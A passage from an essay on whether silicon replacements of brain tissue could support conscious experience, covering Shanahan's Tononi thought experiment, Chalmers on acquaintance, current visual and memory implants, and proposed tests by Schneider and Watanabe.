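Shanahan sets the first aside because the scan is accurate, and it would reflect badly on the twin if no evidence could persuade him. The second seems very unlikely, because Tononi and Koch have called consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever leads the real Tononi to say so has a functional equivalent in the twin. That leaves the third, in which the twin withdraws his objection to functionalism. If the real Tononi wants to keep his own objection, he has to say that the twin is wrong to think he is conscious.

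The false display shows why the first response deserves more attention. Suppose someone shows the real Tononi, whose brain is intact, a fake scan of the same kind. He faces the same three options and makes the same choice, because he functions the same way as the twin. If he gives up his theory, he does so because of a forgery. Doubting the scan would be correct in his case but mistaken in the twin's, and neither man can tell by introspection which case he is in. So if the twin changes his mind, this shows how he weighs his theory against the scan and against his certainty that he is conscious, but it does not show that he is conscious.

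Shanahan recognizes that argument alone will not settle the matter. If asked how he knows that he is not a simulation, Tononi can answer that he is conscious and that, according to the theory, no simulation is. The twin would give the same answer before seeing the scan.

### Torture and the 10,000 dollar offer

To get past this, Shanahan makes the operation reversible. A switch stops the simulation, and the dormant neurons resume their work after being adjusted for everything the simulation has learned. According to the theory, the restored Tononi is as conscious as he was before the operation.

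Suppose that someone replaces Tononi's brain, tortures the twin and then switches the neurons back on. The twin screams and begs for mercy, but according to Tononi's theory he feels nothing. The restored Tononi remembers the torture and complains. When he learns that a simulation was running at the time, he can keep his theory by saying that his memories of pain are false, but that experiencing them now is horrible enough.

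A reader commenting on Schneider's reply suggested how such a memory could mislead. If what a person with blindsight has picked up about their surroundings were transferred into the brain of someone with normal vision, the second person might take it for a record of things the first had consciously seen. The restored Tononi may be making the same mistake about pain. His neurons would be in the same state whether or not the twin had felt anything, so his memory is no better evidence of the twin's pain than the twin's screams.

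Shanahan therefore offers Tononi 10,000 dollars to go through it all again, and promises to erase all memory of the torture before switching back. If the theory is right, Tononi will feel no pain and have no false memory of it, so he would earn the money without suffering. Shanahan suggests that even the theory's most dedicated and impoverished supporter would refuse.

He is probably right about what people would do, but a supporter could refuse without being insincere. Suppose the supporter would want a million dollars to undergo torture that he knew he would feel and then forget, and that he is 95 per cent sure a simulation feels nothing. The expected cost of accepting is 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 50,000 dollars, so he should turn down an offer of 10,000. He should accept only if he is more than 99 per cent sure. Few people are that sure of any theory of consciousness, even the one they think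 is the best available.

A similar offer would embarrass functionalists. Suppose someone offered them 10,000 dollars each to have their brains permanently replaced, with a guarantee that the devices would work perfectly. If functionalism is true, they would lose nothing by accepting. I expect many would refuse, which would show that they have some doubt or are squeamish, but wouldn't change how likely functionalism is to be true.

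### Evidence that only the patient has

Shanahan also asks why Tononi should be any better placed than his twin to claim that he is conscious. He thinks such a claim counts as knowledge only if the person's consciousness helps cause it. On Tononi's theory, this means that high Φ would have to help cause it. Shanahan can imagine a machine that meets this condition because it measures the Φ of any system, including itself, and reports that it is conscious only if its own Φ is high. If the machine were built from neurons, it would report that it was conscious, while a digital copy with low Φ would report that it was not. Such a report would be evidence about the machine's Φ. But nobody becomes certain of being conscious by scanning their own brain and calculating its Φ. Tononi and the twin make the same claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and Φ plays no part in either.

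The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made a more general argument of this kind in 1975. If a functional duplicate of a person could lack experience and still hold all the same beliefs, then experience seems to make no difference to what anyone believes about it. In that case, Shoemaker argued, none of us knows that we have experiences. The doubt about the patient at 90 per cent would then also apply to people who have never had surgery.

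In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), Chalmers argues that an experience can also support a belief by being part of it. Suppose you attend to the colour of a tomato as you see it and think "my experience is like *this*". On his account, the felt quality supplies the content of the thought, so the thought cannot be false. Similarly, a dab of paint on a paint card cannot misrepresent its own colour, even if the name printed on the card is wrong. Chalmers calls our relation to the felt quality *acquaintance*. He thinks we have it only with our own experiences, and that it gives us a reason to believe they are occurring. We cannot form thoughts about our own height in this way, because we can think about height only through measurements and appearances.

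If he is right, the patient may have evidence that the report does not convey. Two patients might say "I see red" in the same tone of voice, with every impulse the same. One is acquainted with an experience of red, which justifies the belief. The other has no experience and so lacks that justification.

However, the account justifies only part of what the patient claims. Chalmers says that ordinary judgements such as "I am in pain" apply a concept the person already had, and can be mistaken. For example, someone braced for a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one. The judgement "The lamp is as bright as ever" also relies on memory. With 90 per cent of the brain replaced, acquaintance could justify the patient in thinking "I am experiencing *this*", but not in thinking that nothing has changed.

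In 1995, Chalmers described Joe as utterly out of touch with his experience. On the later account, if Joe attends to the murky brown in front of him and thinks "it is like *this*", he is right about the brown and goes wrong only when he classifies it as bright yellow. His belief also differs in content from the one the original person would have had, although the two have the same functional organization. That is in tension with the earlier claim that beliefs must show in how a system functions. Joe still cannot use this correct belief to notice that anything is wrong, so the defence is limited.

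Chalmers had claimed that acquaintance can make us certain of our experiences, and Tim Bayne objected in *Chalmers on the Justification of Phenomenal Judgments* (2001) that it cannot. As Chalmers reports the objection, certainty also requires conditions such as paying attention, and we cannot be certain that those conditions hold. Chalmers replies that this shows at most that we might be unsure whether our belief is certain, not that the experience might be absent. He accepts that people can be wrong about whether they have a belief of this kind, and gives the example of someone who tries to form one when there is no felt quality for the thought to pick out. An unconscious duplicate of the patient would be in that position and would be just as confident as the patient.

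Evidence that only the patient can access does not help the surgeon. Even hearing the patient declare "I think, therefore I am" would not help, since Schwitzgebel points out that a short computer program could print it. It is less clear whether the patient gains any evidence. Chalmers writes that there is no point in trying his switch between neurons and chips, because he knows that he would report a constant red. He adds that trying it would leave him even more convinced that organization determines experience, though this would not be a proof. But he would be equally convinced if his experience of the apple had switched between red and blue with each flip. Since he can predict that conviction whichever theory is true, he should not treat it as evidence for either.

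Chalmers could answer that the evidence is the experience of red itself, not the conviction of having it. This is reasonable, since people who are awake seem to know that they are, even though dreamers often believe the same thing. But dreamers can usually tell the dream from waking life once they wake up, whereas a patient switched back to living neurons will remember the hours on silicon as just like the rest, whatever they were actually like.

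## Brain implants and proposed tests

Surgeons already put electronic devices into human brains, though no implant so far comes close to Moravec's operation. Some devices *supply input* to living tissue, while engineers intend others to *replace processing* that the tissue used to do. Reports from patients with the first kind are no evidence about whether silicon can support experience, because living tissue still does the processing.

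### Electrodes in the visual cortex

Many people who lose the use of their eyes or optic nerves still have a working visual cortex. Electrical pulses there make them see spots of light, called *phosphenes*. A team led by Philip Troyk at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), which uses small wireless stimulators with 16 electrodes each. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes the first two people to receive it, and Laws (2026) reports on the third in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*.

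| ICVP participant | Year of surgery | Stimulators | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2022 | 25 | 400 |
| Second | 2024 | 32 | 512 |
| Third | 2026 | 34 | 544 |

The first participant had lost one eye and for seven years could detect only light with the other. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* gives his visual acuity nine months after surgery as 2.3 logMAR or better, measured with striped patterns. Normal sight is 0 logMAR and each unit is a factor of ten, so the finest detail he could see was about 200 times coarser than normal, equivalent to stripes 6 centimetres wide seen from a metre away. With a camera connected to the implant, he could also tell occupied chairs from empty ones.

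According to Laws, the team compares this vision to looking through the holes of a colander. It does not let people recognize faces or read, and they still need a cane.

Other implants have given similarly limited results. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that Orion, a 60-electrode device, let blind people locate fist-sized targets and detect moving bars. *Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes three blind volunteers with 100-channel arrays who gradually learned to recognize some colours, shapes and movements. The experimenters adjusted the pulses according to what the volunteers said they saw. Neuralink had not yet put its own visual implant into a person on 3 December 2026, when Elon Musk said the first operation was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). The product's name, Blindsight, is confusing because people with blindsight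 say they see nothing, while the implant is supposed to make people see phosphenes.

All these devices supply input in place of the eye and optic nerve, and the patient's own cortex does the rest of the visual processing. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* asks for volunteers who had normal or nearly normal sight for at least their first ten years, presumably because their cortex has learned to see. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* describes phosphenes as abstract cues that acquire meaning through memory and the other senses. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation*, built a computer model of the primary visual cortex that predicted the position, size and brightness of the phosphenes people had reported in earlier experiments. They expect the organization of the cortex to limit what users see for the foreseeable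 future. Because living neurons are producing the experience, a defender of the biological view can believe everything these patients say.

*The unexpected sight* describes a trial of this kind in which a volunteer unexpectedly regained some natural sight after experimenters began stimulating his visual cortex. He had been completely blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves, but he became able to perceive light and motion and read large words. The researchers could check his reports by testing his behaviour and recording the electrical activity of his visual system, because his abilities had changed along with his experience. In gradual replacement the abilities stay the same, so an eye test would not help to check a report of changed experience.

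### Memory devices and grown tissue

Work on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories, comes closer to replacing neural processing. Popular Science (2003) described a 2-millimetre-wide silicon chip that the biomedical engineer Theodore Berger hoped would one day substitute for damaged brain regions. Berger based it on mathematical models of circuits in the rat brain and planned to test it on slices of rat hippocampus, using electrodes to intercept and reroute the tissue's signals.

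In 2011, Berger and his colleagues reported tests in living rats of a program that predicted the firing of cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, from the firing of cells in CA3, the region that sends it signals. The rats did worse on a memory task when a drug blocked transmission between neurons, but improved again when the hippocampus was stimulated in patterns derived from the program. In 2018, Robert Hampson, Berger and others tried the method on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. Stimulation based on each patient's own firing patterns improved their short-term memory for pictures by 37 per cent and their performance on a later recognition test by about 35 per cent.

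This resembles the stage of Moravec's operation when the patient holds down the button and a program sends its own output into the brain. But Moravec's electrodes completely override the living layer, whereas the memory device adds its pulses to tissue that is still there and, in the human patients, still working. The device does a small part of the processing, and the hippocampus does the rest.

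Even a complete artificial hippocampus would reveal little about experience. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have severe amnesia, but they can describe what they see and complain of a headache. If a patient with an artificial hippocampus remained conscious, a defender of the biological view could say that the patient's experience had never depended on the replaced tissue.

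Some researchers want to replace lost cortex with living tissue instead of electronics. In 2023, a team at the University of Pennsylvania reported grafting human brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats. Three months later, some neurons in the grafts responded to visual stimuli. Time describes the entrepreneur Max Hodak's plan to combine the two approaches by seeding a chip with stem cells that would grow into the brain and connect with its neurons.

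The rat grafts show that new tissue can begin to take part in a brain's work, but it is still far from doing everything the lost tissue did. Even a perfect graft would not help decide between functionalism and the biological view, because the graft is alive and so both views allow that the patient's experience might survive. It would be interesting to compare a patient who had a graft with one who had a chip doing the same job if only the patient with the chip complained.

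### Schneider's chip test

Schneider proposes using brain chips, once they are good enough, to find out whether silicon can support experience. The patient is awake while a chip takes over a small area of the brain that contributes to experience. The patient then checks whether anything has gone missing, such as part of the visual field. If nothing has, the surgeon moves on to the next area. The chips pass the full test if they replace the whole brain and the patient never notices a loss.

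If the patient notices a gap, the surgeon stops and the engineers try to build a better chip. One failure would prove little, since the cause might be a bad connection. But if they tried for years and never succeeded, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that silicon is the wrong material. Success would show that chips of that design can support experience in the right surroundings, but not that every AI made from them is conscious, because the AI might lack the right organization.

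Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that Schneider distrusts what a fully replaced patient says but trusts the patient after a single small replacement. She reasons that consciousness is unlikely to vanish with one small part, so any loss would come in stages that the patient could assess. They reply that gradual change doesn't prevent mistakes and can even make them easier to make. Someone whose hearing declines over 20 years may think that other people have started to mumble. They also see no reason to assume the loss would come early, while most of the patient's brain is still living tissue. These doubts lead to the audience problem described earlier.

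A reported gap would be more informative than a normal report, but like any complaint during gradual replacement, it would show only that the chip was sending the wrong signals. Years of failure would therefore suggest that silicon cannot do what neurons do, as Cao and Godfrey-Smith suspect, but would not show that a chip that could do so would lack experience.

Udell and Schwitzgebel accept a more modest use of the test. A supporter of integrated information theory, for example, might use gradual replacement to check whether the chips preserve the brain's organization at an intermediate level. A complaint from the patient would show that they had not. But since systems that behave identically can differ in Φ, the absence of complaints would do little to reassure the theory's supporters.

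A reader who commented on Schneider's proposal raised another difficulty. Suppose the surgeon replaces part of your visual cortex with the same part of a friend's brain, and you report a gap. The friend's tissue can certainly support experience, so the gap would not show that it was the wrong material. The tissue might even have an experience that is not joined to yours, and the same could be true of a chip.

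### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has designed a test in which the machine's experience, if it has any, would join the subject's own. He got the idea from split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres seem to have separate experiences. If two natural hemispheres can each have experience and normally share it, he reasons, a natural hemisphere might also share experience with a machine. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* and OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020) describe the procedure, which would go roughly as follows.

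1. Engineers build a machine hemisphere. They map the wiring of a dead person's brain with an electron microscope, simulate the neurons on a computer and train the simulation, perhaps on a lifetime's worth of video.
2. A surgeon cuts the three bundles of fibres that connect the subject's hemispheres and inserts a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue encourages the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet and attach to it.
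3. The sheet connects the subject's left hemisphere to the machine, which takes the place of the right one.
4. The subject looks straight ahead at a scene. The machine now handles the left half of the visual field, as the right hemisphere did.
5. The subject judges whether the two halves appear as a unified whole.

The work is still theoretical. Watanabe told Research Features that the hardware could be ready in a decade or so if all went well, but that tuning the simulation to behave like a living brain would be harder.

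According to the page of Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, if the subject sees the left half of the scene, we "must conclude" that visual consciousness has arisen in the machine. The same conclusion would not follow for an implant like the ICVP, because its electrodes stimulate a living visual cortex that can produce the experience itself. By contrast, Watanabe assumes that the two hemispheres form a "master-master" system, in which each produces the experience of its own half of the visual field rather than merely displaying what the other sends. Too little information crosses between them for the left hemisphere to build a detailed picture of the left half of the scene, so he argues that if the subject sees that half in fine detail, the experience must come from the machine.

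*Split brain* (2017) gives reason to question this assumption. It found that two split-brain patients could not compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field but were still fully aware that something was present, and its subtitle describes their consciousness as undivided. Even if Watanabe is right about natural hemispheres, his conclusion has the same problem as the patient's report in gradual replacement.

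#### What the living hemisphere can say

The subject speaks using the living left hemisphere, which gets information about the left half of the scene only from the machine's signals. If an unconscious machine sent the same signals as a conscious one, the subject would give the same answer.

The answer cannot reveal any extra detail in the machine either. Suppose an experimenter briefly shows one of 16 equally likely shades of grey on the left, and the connection can carry only four different signals about it. The subject's living hemisphere can then distinguish at most four groups of shades, so even with the best strategy the subject will name the right shade only 25 per cent of the time. A conscious machine might experience all 16 shades distinctly, but the subject could not report those extra distinctions.

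The machine could give its own answer, for instance by moving the subject's left hand to point at the right shade. But then a device would be producing the report, and the test was meant to avoid having to trust a device.

Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, accepts much of this. He writes that if the machine is conscious, the subject should be able to tell some pair of objects apart by how they look, even though nothing the connection carries distinguishes them. He says that this clearly violates the laws of physics, but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains too. His evidence is that people see a unified scene and can do things like judge whether a pattern is symmetrical, even though too little information crosses between the hemispheres to explain these abilities.

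Two hemispheres could judge whether a pattern is symmetrical while exchanging very little information. Suppose each hemisphere sees one half of a pattern, with several hundred black and white squares in each half. Both could take the same random selection of positions, mirrored left to right, and work out whether the number of black squares in it is odd or even. If the halves do not match, the two answers will differ half the time. Each check requires sending only one bit between the hemispheres, and ten checks, each with a new random selection, would miss a mismatch about once in 1,000 times. Brains may not use this method, but it shows that good performance on the task requires neither exchanging the whole pattern nor violating the laws of physics.

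Watanabe's own explanation is that consciousness is the small, chaotic fluctuations in neural activity that spread through the whole brain. A change in one hemisphere alters the fluctuations in the other, but nobody could infer the cause of the change from them, so he does not count them as information in the normal sense. However, if the fluctuations help the subject give the right answer, they must carry information about the scene, even if nobody could decode it. They would then be part of the boundary signals, and an unconscious machine could in principle send them too. If they don't affect the answer, the answer is not evidence about them.

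He also suggests an experiment on animals with two living hemispheres. Researchers would cut the natural connection between the hemispheres and replace it with an artificial one that can filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match pictures across the two halves of its visual field only when the fluctuations were included, he would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. The result would be good evidence that the fluctuations carry something useful for the task. It would not settle whether experience consists of them, because matching pictures correctly shows only that the hemispheres can share information.

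Watanabe might reply that the test is meant to let us see *for ourselves*, as *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024) puts it. Scientists who doubted the subject's report could have the operation too. But as with Chalmers's switch between neurons and chips, a scientist who came back convinced would have been just as convinced if the machine had felt nothing.

### Which biological views can an experiment test?

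Klatzmann and Doerig, in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, explain why these tests keep running into the same obstacle. They divide biological views into two types. According to *Type A*, machines could do all the information processing a brain does, but only living tissue doing it would have experience. According to *Type B*, experience depends on ways of processing information that living tissue has and machines lack.

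They argue that no experiment could support a Type A view. Scientists learn about other people's experience from what those people say and do. On a Type A view, a chip could process information exactly as the tissue did, and the patient would then say and do the same things. Every experiment would therefore give the same result whether or not the patient's experience had survived.

A test that measures the brain directly can still depend on people's reports. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, by Bayne, Seth and colleagues, discusses one in which researchers apply a magnetic pulse to a person's head and measure how complex the brain's electrical response is. Someone who cannot speak or move can pass if the response is as complex as in people who can answer questions. Bayne and colleagues warn that such a test may detect the ability to report rather than experience itself, and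 that a test reliable in humans may not be reliable in machines. A patient whose brain is half silicon falls between the two. If the silicon devices responded to the pulse just as the missing neurons would have, the patient would pass at every stage of the operation.

Klatzmann and Doerig think real implants already raise the problem. They mention a blind patient who reported seeing phosphenes when researchers stimulated the visual cortex. They claim that someone with a Type A view must always doubt this report, because the implant is not alive. That seems too strong, because the implant only supplied input and the patient's living cortex did the processing. Someone with a Type A view can therefore accept the report as readily as anyone else's. The doubt would become serious only if a device took over the work of the cortex.

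A Type B view makes predictions that an experiment could check, provided its defenders can show both that living tissue can do something machines cannot and that experience depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find that most proposals have addressed only one of these points. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, for example, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same. Cao argues that some features of neurons would be extremely hard to build into a machine, but has not shown that experience depends on them.

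Their example is the continuous activity of neurons, which digital computers can only approximate. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation behaves quite differently from the original. But the weather is chaotic too, and computers still capture the size, speed and formation of hurricanes. A defender of a Type B view would have to say which feature of experience depends on the exact values of the brain's activity, and then show that experience changes when those values do.

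Schneider's chip test would suit a theory of this kind. One such theory might be that seeing depends on a particular process in the dendrites that no chip can carry out. It would predict that if a chip took over part of a patient's visual cortex, the patient would see less and would probably say so. If many patients noticed no change and passed every eye test, that would be evidence against the theory. Its defenders could still say that the process matters for experience even though it makes no difference to what the brain does, but they would then hold a Type A view instead of a Type B one.

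A successful Type B theory might also be compatible with functionalism. If experience requires a kind of processing that only living tissue can perform, the right functional organization could be enough for experience even though no machine could have that organization.

#### An untestable view may still be true

The best reply for Type A views is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, although no evidence of the number survives. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether the patient at 90 per cent still sees the lamp, even if no report or measurement could reveal it. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A view could in principle be true, but they object that it is useless to scientists because "we can never gather any scientific evidence to support it".

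The same complaint applies to the claim that the patient's experience *survives* on working chips. Someone who holds this view also predicts normal reports at every stage, and cannot point to any result that a Type A view would not also predict. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues similarly that science cannot settle whether to attribute consciousness to an AI system or to deny it. Untestability therefore gives us no reason to prefer functionalism to a Type A view.

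A functionalist might answer that functionalism has a better record, because changes in people's experience go along with changes in how their brains process information. But in every person studied so far, living tissue has done most or all of the processing, so the record fits equally well with the claim that experience depends on the processing and the claim that it depends on living tissue doing the processing. Klatzmann and Doerig warn defenders of biological views not to generalize from the fact that all known conscious beings are alive, since all of them also live on Earth. Functionalists should be just as careful about extending what they have learned from living brains to a brain made of chips.
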